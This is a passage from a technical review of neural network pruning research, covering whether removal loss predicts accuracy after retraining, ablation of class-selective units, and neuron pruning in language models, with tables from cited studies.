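When two filters were removed from the second layer, the mask with the lower removal loss was more accurate after retraining in about 88% of pairs, but when eight were removed from the first layer, it was less accurate in most pairs. Both cases have 45 possible masks, so the number of masks does not explain the difference.

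The correlation also weakened when half the filters were removed from each of several layers at once. It was −0.05 for the first and second layers, −0.01 for the first and third, −0.26 for the second and third, and −0.14 for all three. The paper calls these tests exhaustive too, but two layers have 252 × 252 = 63,504 possible masks, more than the total number of models trained. The p-values suggest samples of about 1,000 masks each. For the first and third layers, the anomaly ratio was 68.1%, so a random mask would usually have done better than the one with the lowest removal loss.

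How well removal loss predicts performance after retraining seems to depend on which layers lose filters as well as how many. Feng and colleagues conclude that it stops being predictive once the network as a whole has lost too many filters. That is broadly right, but the second layer kept a correlation of −0.44 with 80% of its filters gone, and pruning all three layers gave a stronger correlation than pruning did for two of the three pairs of layers.

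The correlation also weakened when the digits were replaced with harder images, of clothing or Japanese cursive characters, and when the network was made deeper or its first layer wider. The paper gives this as the reason an idea that suited the networks of the 1980s fails on modern ones.

### ResNet56, VGG19 and ResNet18

A larger network has too many possible masks to try them all, so for three standard classifiers Feng and colleagues drew a random sample, typically about 1,000 masks. Each mask removed half the filters from every layer they pruned.

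| Network | Images | τ | Anomaly ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56 | CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 25.3% |
| VGG19 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 71.2% |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.19 | 36.9% |

With 1,000 masks and no real relationship, τ would have a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the first two values are consistent with chance. The value for ResNet18 is larger but has the wrong sign. For that network, in about 60% of pairs, the mask that did more damage at first gave the better network after retraining.

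The anomaly ratios look more favourable to removal loss. The lowest-loss mask beat about three quarters of the random ones on ResNet56 and 63% on ResNet18. On VGG19 it beat only 29%, so a mask picked at random would probably have done better. But each ratio is the final rank of a single mask. A random pick has a one in four chance of doing as well as the lowest-loss mask did on ResNet56, and almost a 30% chance of doing as badly as the one on VGG19. These results are therefore too weak to show that removal loss is either useful or harmful.

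Feng and colleagues' 2026 revision extends the analysis to pruning by weight magnitude and by the first-order Taylor score. None of the new correlations differed significantly from zero. The revision also covers gradual pruning, in which 10% of a ResNet50's parameters were removed in each of five rounds, with retraining after every round. The loss just after pruning still did not reliably predict final performance.

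They argue that these results explain why plain weight norms perform about as well as scores derived from the loss. If removal loss does not predict performance after retraining, estimating it more accurately does not help. This is plausible, although the scores also perform similarly partly because many of their rankings are similar.

### A vision transformer and TinyLLaVA

ViT-B/16 classifies images with attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the image, instead of convolutional filters. Feng and colleagues removed half the heads in each of the model's 12 layers and retrained it for 300 epochs, which took so much computation that they tested only ten masks. Of the 45 pairs of masks, 26 were counterexamples, which gives a τ of 0.16.

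With only ten masks, τ would have a standard deviation of about 0.25 if there were no real relationship, so 0.16 is compatible with a weak correlation in either direction. The mask with the lowest loss ranked third in accuracy after retraining, at 76.24% compared with 76.32% for the best.

TinyLLaVA-3.1B is a language model that answers questions about images. Feng and colleagues removed about 44% of the individual weights in its language part and compared four ways of choosing which to remove.

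| Which weights the method removes | Loss before retraining | Mean score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Shares per layer set by principal component analysis | 1.16 | 61.04 |
| The smallest in the whole language part | 1.17 | 61.04 |
| The smallest in each layer, in equal shares | 1.24 | 61.40 |
| Fewer from layers with many outlying weights | 1.35 | 61.36 |

The means are over five benchmarks. The published averages are higher (76.28 to 76.75) because they divide the sum of the five scores by four. The two methods with the lowest losses gave the two worst models, so in four of the six pairs the method with the lower loss gave the worse model. One other pair is a tie. But the four models are only 0.36 points apart, and the unpruned model's mean is just 61.72. Ordinary variation between training runs could easily produce that order.

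### The narrow range of random masks

A more serious problem for the three convolutional networks and the vision transformer is that random masks may all do about the same amount of damage. That would hide a relationship that holds over a wider range of damage.

Suppose a layer has 512 filters, of which half do nothing and each of the others adds 1 to the loss when removed. Removing 256 filters at random adds 128 on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.7, so nearly all of 1,000 random masks would add between 110 and 146. Removing exactly the idle half would add nothing, but a random sample will never contain a mask close to that. A correlation computed from such a sample reflects only small differences around 128, and cannot show whether a mask that adds 0 would give a better network than one that adds 128.

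A standard ResNet56 has roughly 10^280 masks that remove half the filters from the first layer of every residual block. The lowest-loss mask among 1,000 of them is far from the minimum loss that "oracle" implies.

Before retraining, the ten pruned vision transformers had losses between 6.98 and 7.07. A classifier that gives all 1,000 ImageNet classes the same probability has a loss of ln 1000, or about 6.91, so all ten were worse than uniform guessing. Small differences in loss between networks that perform this badly are unlikely to reflect how much useful structure each still has. Yet all ten recovered to between 74% and 76% accuracy after retraining.

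The single-layer tests on LeNet5-Mini avoid this problem because they include every mask, and they also produced the strongest correlations. Sampling may partly explain why widening the first layer weakened the correlation, since the best and worst masks make up a smaller share of the total in a wider layer. It cannot explain the effect of harder images or greater depth, because those changes leave the layer with the same 252 masks. So task complexity probably matters, though the near-zero correlations for the large networks may exaggerate how much.

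A better test would compare masks that pruning methods actually choose, as Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020) had already done for individual weights in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*. They pruned three networks heavily, removing almost 99% of the weights from the smallest one. They used weight magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage and two other estimates of removal loss, varying the number of steps and the settings. They compared removal loss with the increase in error after retraining. Both measure harm, so a good guide should give a positive correlation. Spearman's correlation was 0.67 for a small network on handwritten digits, 0.27 for VGG11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.20 for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

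These correlations have the expected sign, but the two for CIFAR-10 are weak, even though removal loss varied a good deal. On the ResNet18, removing weights by magnitude raised the loss by 2.23, while removing them by the best estimate of removal loss raised it by 1.22. After retraining, both pruned versions had the same error, 0.2 points above the original network's. In both CIFAR-10 networks, the difference in training loss between the two methods disappeared after one epoch.

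Laurent and colleagues also removed weights at random from across the whole network. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network could not be retrained, and its error stayed at 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes. Performance after retraining therefore differed much more between random and score-based masks than among the score-based masks, which differed very little. This supports the objection about narrow ranges, but it does not prove that removal loss made the difference. Random removal takes roughly the same share of weights from every layer, whereas score-based removal takes more from some layers than from others, and this uneven removal alone may have kept the network trainable.

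### A tenth of the retraining

Noise could also push a correlation towards zero. If the masks that Feng and colleagues compared differ in performance after retraining by no more than the ordinary variation between training runs, nothing measured before retraining could predict their order.

Another experiment by Feng and colleagues makes noise unlikely to be the whole explanation. They retrained pruned networks for only a tenth of the usual time, with the learning rate schedule shortened to match, and the resulting accuracy was highly correlated with accuracy after full retraining. If the differences in final accuracy were pure noise, a short run would not reproduce them unless both runs shared the same random ordering of the images. Networks pruned with some masks do seem to recover better than others, and the loss before retraining largely fails to reflect that difference.

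This suggests that engineers could retrain several candidates briefly and continue with the best. Ten trial runs of this length take as much computation as one full run. This method measures how well a network can recover, so it does not show which filters the original network was using.

### Pruning without retraining

When Feng and colleagues call removal loss "invalid", they mean as a way of choosing filters before retraining. Their finding doesn't affect its validity as a measurement of what the original network uses. Even a τ of exactly zero would only mean that how heavily a network uses a set of filters doesn't predict how well it can learn to work without them.

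They also accept that removal loss is still useful when nobody retrains the pruned network. Their example is SparseGPT, which removes individual weights from a language model while keeping each layer's outputs close to the original. It does better than removing the smallest weights. SparseGPT is an imperfect example because it measures the error in a layer's output instead of the loss, and it adjusts the remaining weights as it goes, which is already a kind of repair. Wanda, a related method, gives a cleaner comparison because it leaves the remaining weights unchanged. It scores each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of the input it acts on.

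In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025) compared both methods to magnitude pruning, with and without a repair step. They removed two of every four neighbouring weights. For the repair, they adjusted the remaining weights one block of layers at a time so that each block's output on 256 text samples matched the original model's. The table gives average accuracy in percent on seven language tasks.

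| Model | Repair | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | No | 33.3 | 36.8 | 38.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Yes | 39.3 | 43.1 | 42.9 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | No | 47.5 | 48.6 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Yes | 49.0 | 52.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | No | 41.2 | 59.2 | 60.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Yes | 61.5 | 61.5 | 61.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | No | 51.1 | 69.3 | 69.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Yes | 69.0 | 69.9 | 69.4 |

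On the two larger Qwen models, the choice of score made a difference of 18 points or more without repair and less than one point with it. On the smallest model, a gap of almost four points remained after repair. On LLaMA-2-7B, Wanda's lead over magnitude grew from 1.1 points to 3.3 with repair. Wagner and colleagues conclude that the choice of score matters less as models grow, which fits most of their results. In the large models, much of the damage from pruning by magnitude was easy to undo.

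Damage measured just after pruning can look far worse than it does after retraining. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, removed half the parameters of a model with the Llama-3.1-8B design by making its layers narrower. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token (a word or piece of a word), so lower is better. Just after pruning, perplexity was near 36,800, so high that the model was useless. After retraining on 50 billion tokens, it was 9.01. A model of the same shape trained from random weights on the same tokens reached only 11.17, so the pruned weights had retained much of what the original model had learned. Perplexity just after pruning did not reveal this, and Xu and colleagues call it a poor predictor of final quality.

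How well a model recovers also depends on the retraining data. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) reports that pruning damages a language model's ability to follow instructions faster than its other abilities, and that retraining works best on text written as instructions. The same pruned model could therefore seem to have lost that ability permanently or temporarily, depending on the retraining data. The study also found that the importance ranking of a model's units shifts more as a larger share of them is removed, so a ranking made before heavy pruning may not hold for the pruned model.

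## Units that respond to one class, and what happens when they are removed

The experiments so far averaged removal losses over all inputs. An average can hide the importance of a unit like filter B in the four-filter network, which matters only for otters. Large networks also have units that respond mainly to one kind of object, and many researchers study them to learn how a network recognises things. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues found that removing such units usually did no more damage than removing others. Later studies measured the damage to each class separately and found that it could be severe.

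### The selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues adapted a measure from neuroscience. They average a unit's activation over the test images of each class. If μ_max is the highest of these class averages and μ_rest is the average over all the other classes, then

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The index is 0 when the average response is the same for every class, and 1 when the unit responds to a single class. In the four-filter network, filter A has a selectivity of 0, while B, C and D have a selectivity of 1. Removing B alone causes an error but removing C alone does not, so a unit the network needs can have the same selectivity as a redundant copy.

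When there are many classes, even a fairly unselective unit gets a high selectivity value. Suppose a unit has an average response of 1 to ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 0 to the rest. Then μ_rest is 9/999, or about 0.009, and the selectivity is 0.98. A unit that responds to only a tenth of the images in one class, and to nothing else, gets a perfect 1. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found that the units ranked as most selective in AlexNet missed many images of their class, responded to many images of other classes, or both.

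### Selectivity and overall damage

Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero, without retraining, and recorded the change in test loss. In a fully connected network for handwritten digits, the Spearman correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

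Pooling the layers explains some of this. Units in later layers are more selective, and removing them does less damage, so selectivity and damage are negatively correlated across the network even if selectivity makes no difference within any layer. Amjad and colleagues describe this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data disappears or reverses within the groups. Within single layers of their ReLU networks, cumulatively removing the neurons with the most information about the class generally did more damage than removing random ones. *Shannon observables* (2025) reports a similar problem in tiny digit classifiers, where a magnitude-based score had a correlation of −0.30 with damage when the layers were pooled.

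But pooling is not the whole explanation, because in the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was negative within the early layers, though absent in the later ones. Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, also found negative correlations within layers when they removed each of the 4,096 units in two fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG-19. The correlations were −0.43 and −0.09 in AlexNet, and −0.32 and −0.10 in VGG-19. Batch normalisation may account for some of the disagreement with Amjad and colleagues, who found only a weak relationship in networks that use it. The convolutional networks of Morcos and colleagues also used it. But it cannot explain the results of Kanda and colleagues, because the standard AlexNet and VGG-19 do not use it.

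High selectivity therefore doesn't show that the network as a whole depends on a unit, or that the network would be better off without its selective units. When Kanda and colleagues removed many units at once, networks left with a mixture of more and less selective units were more accurate than those left with only one kind.

### Generalisation and cumulative ablation

Morcos and colleagues also removed units in random order and plotted accuracy against the number removed. They compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on partly or fully shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising the images. The memorising networks lost accuracy on their training images much faster.

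The same held for networks trained only on correct labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks of identical design, the five that generalised best to new images tolerated more ablation than the five that generalised worst. In another experiment, on 192 networks trained with different settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

Because units were removed in random order, these experiments test how much a network relies on its units in general, not whether a score can identify the important ones. They do suggest why scores may be less useful in networks that generalise well. If a network generalises well partly by distributing its computation over many units, removing any one of them does little damage, which leaves little difference between units for a score to predict.

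### Damage to individual classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured the change in accuracy for each class separately. Their main example is an AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One filter in the network's last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

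The overall drop is the average of the 365 class drops, so these two classes contribute (23 + 15)/365, or about 0.10 points, roughly half of the total. Removing a filter that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, which by itself lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points. In this layer, removing any one filter lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point, but for more than half of the filters, it lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

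Whichever filter is removed, one of the 365 classes will always come out worst, so the largest drop partly reflects chance. To test for this, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions in the layer's activation space, each a combination of filters. The largest class drops were smaller than when they removed individual filters, so individual filters seem to be specialised.

Removing a more selective unit tended to lower overall accuracy less but hurt the worst-hit class more. The l1-norm was the only property tested that was associated with greater damage on both measures. The paper suggests that this may be why the l1-norm works well for pruning.

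They also trained a simple classifier to predict which class would be harmed most by removing a unit, using the unit's selectivity for every class. It was right for 38% of the units in two networks it had not seen, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. Selectivity therefore carries information about which class depends most on a unit, although the classifier was wrong for most units.

These results are compatible with the weak correlations for overall damage, because removing a unit that matters to only one of 365 classes can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. But this limit does not explain the CIFAR-10 result, because losing one of ten classes could lower accuracy by up to 10 points. Redundancy is a more likely explanation, at least in the later layers. Batch normalisation may also contribute, since Zhou and colleagues found that adding it to AlexNet reduced the damage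 that removing a single unit did to the worst-hit class.

Removing several units shows how redundant they are. For each class, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever unit in the last convolutional layer lowered that class's accuracy most. The average class lost about 28 points after five removals and more than 40 after ten, while removing the same number of random units made a negligible difference. A class can therefore depend on a small group of units, but the experiment doesn't show that selectivity would have found that group, because they chose units by how much removing them lowered accuracy.

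### Twenty filters for recognising ski resorts

A small group of units may also be enough to recognise a class. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, using a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. They ranked the 512 filters in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt recognition of ski resorts in training images. They then removed sets of filters and, without retraining, tested the network on other images.

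The ski resort column gives the network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from all other scenes, with the two groups weighted equally. A network that never predicts "ski resort" scores 50%. The other column gives ordinary accuracy over all 365 classes, where chance is 0.27%.

| Filters removed | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
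| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the top four filters, which respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered ski resort accuracy to 64.0%. On average over the 365 classes, removing the 20 most important filters for a class lowered accuracy for that class to 53.0%. Removing all the other filters and keeping those 20 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

Removing the 20 filters must also have hurt recognition of other scenes, because overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points and misclassifying every ski resort would account for at most 0.27. This makes sense, since houses and trees appear in many kinds of scene. A class can therefore depend on a filter that is not very selective for it, and a search for selective filters alone could miss that filter. Bau and colleagues also found that the filters that best matched a recognisable concept tended to be important for many classes. In *Ablation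 Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), some units mattered for most classes, some only for specific ones, and some not at all.

### Raising and lowering selectivity during training

Ablation measures how much a finished network uses a unit. It cannot show whether the network had to develop selective units in the first place. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the loss:

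new loss = usual loss − α × (mean selectivity)

They average selectivity within each layer and then over the layers. Training minimises the loss, so a positive α encourages selective units and a negative α discourages them.

Discouraging selectivity did little harm. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, mean selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 at α = −1, and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the extra term, and below 0.10 accuracy fell steadily. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 points of accuracy when its mean selectivity fell by a factor of 20.

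Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength Leavitt and Morcos tried, to about 25% on Tiny ImageNet at α = 5. At a strength of 2, the networks trained for low selectivity were 6 points more accurate than those trained for high selectivity, so the drop can't be explained only by an extra term interfering with training. Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the low-selectivity networks had moved the class information into combinations of units. The most selective combination they could find also became less selective, except in the final two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed.

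Leavitt and Morcos conclude that selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. This is well supported as a claim about what networks can learn, but less so as a claim about ordinary networks, because a network trained without selective units may work differently from one that has them. The AlexNet that stops recognizing half its waterfalls when one filter is removed does rely on that filter, even if another AlexNet could do without a similar one. Leavitt and Morcos also report overall accuracy, which is a poor measure of the effect on single classes. The timing of selectivity may matter too, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity is important for learning in the first epochs.

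Their later essay, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), suggests that studying class selectivity in single neurons may distract from understanding how a network functions. That seems fair for overall performance, but the per-class results are harder to dismiss.

### Tests on sound, faces and image noise

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested selective units in other kinds of network. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) studied a model trained on unlabelled sound. They measured how often each neuron was active on each class and computed the entropy of those frequencies. Low entropy means the neuron is active mainly on a few classes. When they silenced 22 neurons associated with both angry and happy speech, accuracy fell on those two emotions and changed little on the others. Silencing 22 random neurons had smaller, scattered effects.

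Their test on music was less clear. Silencing 26 neurons associated with both classical music and jazz improved the recognition of country and pop, while silencing random neurons changed nothing. This suggests that the 26 neurons influence classification, but better recognition of country and pop is not evidence that the network needs them to recognize classical music and jazz.

AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, trained a model so that units with similar responses lie close together, as neurons do in the brain. The model developed clusters selective for faces, scenes and other categories, and suppressing a cluster impaired the model's perception selectively. The effects may have been specific because grouping similar units makes it easier to remove redundant units together.

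*Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning* (2025) uses selectivity to make a classifier forget a class. It prunes the filters that respond much more strongly to that class than to the others, which does little harm to performance on the remaining classes.

A selective response does not prove that a unit has a causal role. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) identified 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy kind of image noise, but restoring those neurons did not improve the reconstructed images. Selectivity for a class is therefore a good reason to suspect that the class depends on a unit, but confirming this requires removing the unit and measuring accuracy on that class.

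### Low scores for units that one class needs

APoZ and mean activation tend to give low ranks to units that respond to one class, as they did with filter B. If a unit is zero on every image outside one of 365 equally common classes, its APoZ is at least 99.7%. Even if its activation averages 10 on that class, its mean activation over all images is only 0.027.

Real selective units are often active on more inputs than this. When Leavitt and Morcos raised selectivity, most units were still active on at least 80% of inputs. If a unit averages 10 on one of 365 classes and outputs 0.1 on the rest, its selectivity is 0.98, but its APoZ is close to 0%, the best possible score. Its mean activation is only 0.13, which still ranks it low. Mean activation therefore underrates selective units in more cases than APoZ does, although a feature map that is active somewhere on most images can still be zero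 at most positions and so have a high APoZ.

These low ranks are often right as estimates of overall need. Kanda and colleagues also measured sparseness, which is related to APoZ because it is high for units that respond strongly to only a few images. In the first of the two fully connected layers they tested, sparseness had a correlation of −0.51 for AlexNet and −0.41 for VGG-19 with the increase in loss after a unit was removed, so removing sparse units tended to do less damage. But among 597 selective AlexNet units whose removal lowered the total loss, removing a unit typically raised the loss on its own category, which a check of the total loss alone would miss.

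*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) compares average and selective scores more directly, in a language model. Switching off the 28 neurons (about 0.006% of the total) whose impact differed most between examples of the target task and random text lowered performance by 17.8%. Switching off the 28 with the highest impact averaged over all inputs hardly affected performance, and neither did switching off 28 random ones.

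Pruning can do similar damage to rare classes. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) pruned classifiers of medical images and found that rare diseases generally lost accuracy earlier than common ones, and lost more of it. This happened with every pruning method, but scores that use gradients preserved individual classes substantially better than weight magnitude or random choice. Repeated pruning can make the problem worse. *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs* (2025) describes a cycle in which a class loses accuracy, its filters therefore get lower scores, and the next round of pruning removes them. Scoring filters only on the relevant classes does not reliably fix this if the score itself is poor, as results for the class-specific sensitivity score on 52 ImageNet classes showed.

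Uneven damage can come from the pruning recipe as well as from undervalued units. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) studied small networks that detect attacks on internet-connected devices, and found that most of the damage to particular classes came from a recipe that removes too much of the first layer. Changing the recipe avoids that part of the damage. In three families of language models, *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that rarely active features survived pruning far better than frequent ones. Those features are patterns of activity across many neurons, and the pruning removed individual weights, so the result does not show that deleting a whole rarely active neuron is safe.

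## Language models pruned by score and at random

Researchers prune attention heads, neurons and experts in language models much as they prune filters. A language model splits text into tokens and represents each one as a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which its layers update in turn. Nearly all current models are transformers. Each transformer layer has attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and contains thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number (its activation) from the residual stream, multiplies its outgoing weights by that number and adds the result back to the stream. In most recent models, the activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which first passes through a smooth function similar to the ReLU, so every neuron has two rows of incoming weights. A mixture-of-experts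 model replaces a layer's feed-forward network with many separate ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them.

In early work on BERT, a language model from 2018, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) ranked attention heads by a gradient-based score and removed a large share of them with little loss in performance and no retraining (*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*). Later papers, such as *Effective Model Pruning* (Wang, Guralnik and colleagues, 2026), treat it as established that many heads are redundant. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) retrained subnetworks made of the highest-ranked parts of BERT and compared them with retrained subnetworks made of random parts and of the lowest-ranked parts. The highest-ranked subnetworks did best, but even the worst recovered well, much like the randomly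 pruned VGG-16.

### Neurons removed without retraining

Scores do seem to beat chance in ordinary language models when nobody retrains them. Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, tested this on eight models with 360 million to 32 billion parameters, using a score that starts from a neuron's capacity:

capacity = ‖outgoing weights‖ × √(average of activation²)

This is the typical size of what the neuron adds to the residual stream. It stays the same under the rescaling that changes mean activation and the l1-norm. The score itself, removal value, compares a neuron's capacity c with the total capacity E of the N neurons in its layer:

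removal value = N × c / (E − c)

Within a layer, removal value ranks neurons exactly as capacity does. The rest of the formula matters only for comparing neurons in different layers.

Aguilar pruned each model to seven levels, keeping between 95% and 25% of the feed-forward neurons, without retraining. Performance was measured as the model's lowest accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 25%. The table shows differences in percentage points, averaged over the seven levels, with standard errors from three runs. The first results column compares removal value with random choice when every layer loses the same share of neurons. The second gives results when removal value also determines how many neurons each layer keeps.

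| Model | Removal value minus random choice | Widths set by score minus equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | +3.9 ± 0.7 | −1.1 ± 0.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | +1.7 ± 0.6 | +0.9 ± 0.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +1.6 ± 1.3 | +2.1 ± 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | +4.3 ± 0.2 | +1.6 ± 0.1 |
| Mistral-7B | +13.8 ± 2.4 | −2.9 ± 0.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +10.9 ± 2.0 | +0.2 ± 0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | +3.0 ± 0.3 | −1.6 ± 0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.9 ± 3.0 | +0.4 ± 0.3 |

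Pruning by removal value did better than random pruning in all eight models, although its lead on Qwen3-1.7B is too small to distinguish from noise. The averages probably understate its advantage under light pruning, because models pruned by either method may be close to guessing when only a quarter of their neurons remain. The score doesn't need much data. Aguilar measured activations on only 365 tokens of text for Mistral-7B, which showed the largest lead.

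Mittal and colleagues had found almost no such advantage immediately after cutting filters from VGG-16. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but one difference is that none of the scores in the VGG-16 study directly uses a unit's outgoing weights.

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, also found an advantage over chance. They used four Qwen2.5 models specialised for mathematics or programming, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and scored each neuron by how much more active it is on its model's speciality than on other text:

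selectivity = (mean activation on target task − mean activation on other text) / standard deviation

The activations are absolute values, and the other text consists of reading comprehension and everyday conversation. Siam and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring neurons in every layer, at seven levels from 5% to 35%. Before any retraining, this preserved more accuracy than random removal at every level in all four models. They drew the random sets with only two seeds, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but luck is unlikely to explain a lead in all 28 comparisons.

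The models still need some of their low-scoring neurons, even though removing these does less damage than removing neurons at random. When the lowest-scoring 5% were removed from the 1.5-billion-parameter programming model, its success rate fell from 62.8% to 47.6%, or 25 fewer of the 164 test problems solved. The larger mathematics model fell only from 94.5% to 93.3% with 5% removed, but dropped to 57.9% with 35% removed. One reason for the losses is that selectivity measures a difference between tasks. Siam and colleagues point out that a neuron with a mean activation of 0.5 on mathematics and 0.8 on other text can get the same score as one with 0.1 and 0.4, even though the first is much more active on mathematics.

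High selectivity was a better guide to which units the models needed. Removing the most selective 5% brought the models close to failure, and removing 10% reduced their accuracy on the target task to zero. Their answers on the other text stayed fairly similar in meaning to the original models' answers, so the damage was at least partly specific to the task.

Accuracy also did not reflect all of the damage. Without its 30% least selective neurons, the larger mathematics model still answered 68.7% of the problems correctly, but 99.7% of its outputs ended in endless repetition, mostly after a complete answer. Some neurons that mattered little for solving problems were apparently needed for the model to stop generating text.

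Siam and colleagues then retrained the selectively pruned models by training a small number of added weights. At 35% pruning, the larger mathematics model recovered from 57.9% to 73.8% and the smaller programming model from 6.7% to 31.1%. After retraining, the smaller programming model scored higher with 15% of its neurons removed (51.2%) than with 5% removed (48.8%), but the difference is only four problems. The researchers compared selective with random pruning before retraining, so that comparison concerns only which neurons the models were using.

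### Random choice ahead in a mixture-of-experts model

Pruning neurons by removal value did worse than pruning them at random in a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active for any one token. Aguilar removed neurons inside the experts and made every expert keep the same number, as some deployment software requires. With half the neurons left and no retraining, random pruning scored up to 16 points higher.

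A deficit this large suggests that the ranking placed the wrong units highest, as with sensitivity in VGG-16, unless the random draws were unusually lucky. The equal widths alone cannot explain the deficit, because they constrain both methods in the same way. A more likely cause is that the router sends each expert only some of the tokens, so activations are poorly measured in an expert that rarely receives the kind of text used for scoring. Aguilar does not test this, and limits the conclusion about pruning to models without experts.

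Removal value also lost its advantage when Aguilar used it to protect neurons instead of removing them. In these experiments, a model learns 150 invented facts while the weights of a chosen set of its neurons are frozen. If the score finds the neurons behind the model's existing abilities, freezing them should preserve those abilities. With 40% of the neurons in Qwen3-1.7B frozen, accuracy on the old tasks was 44.8% for neurons chosen by removal value and 44.2% for random ones, a difference well within the noise. A frozen neuron still takes its input from the residual stream, which the rest of the model keeps changing, so its output can change even though its weights don't.

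Some pruning scores for individual weights had the same problem. Aguilar froze all the attention weights and about 35% of the feed-forward weights in the same model, this time with faster training. Accuracy on the old tasks was 42.6% when the frozen feed-forward weights were chosen at random, 45.8% when they were those ranked highest by Wanda, and 42.9% when they were those ranked highest by RIA, another pruning score. Accuracy was 50.2% with a score designed for freezing, which ignores a weight's size and estimates how much a small change to the weight would disturb the network's output. The weights that do the most damage when set to zero are therefore not necessarily the ones that do the most damage when training changes them.

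### Four statistics of the same weights

Weight norms did about as well as more elaborate scores in image classifiers, but they can fail badly in a language model. Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, removed 10% of the feed-forward neurons from Llama-3.2-1B, using four scores based only on a neuron's two rows of incoming weights, and did not retrain the models. The table gives perplexity on WikiText, a set of encyclopedia articles, and LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

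| Score | Definition | WikiText | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | | 11.96 | 5.42 |
| Peak-to-peak magnitude | Largest weight plus the size of the most negative one, added over both rows | 18.37 | 17.89 |
| Variance | Variance of the weights, added over both rows | 58.03 | 407.21 |
| l2-norm | l2-norms of the two rows, added | too large to compute | 551.10 |
| Product of l1-norms | l1-norms of the two rows, multiplied | too large to compute | 1,522.95 |

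For three of the four scores, removing the tenth of the neurons ranked least important wrecked the model. These scores therefore ranked some essential neurons near the bottom, but without a random baseline we cannot tell whether they did worse than chance.

Peak-to-peak magnitude, the score that worked, depends on the most extreme weights in each row, while the other three scores depend on all 2,048. Suppose every weight in a row is 0.02 or −0.02, and we change one of them to 0.5. The l1-norm rises by about 1%, the l2-norm by 14% and the variance by 30%, but the peak-to-peak magnitude becomes 13 times as large. A neuron with a single huge weight can therefore have an ordinary norm. In the table, the scores that respond less to such a weight did more damage, with the l1-based score doing the most and peak-to-peak magnitude the least. This fits the idea that the collapse came from losing a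 few neurons with extreme weights, but Martra did not test it, and four scores on one model are weak evidence.

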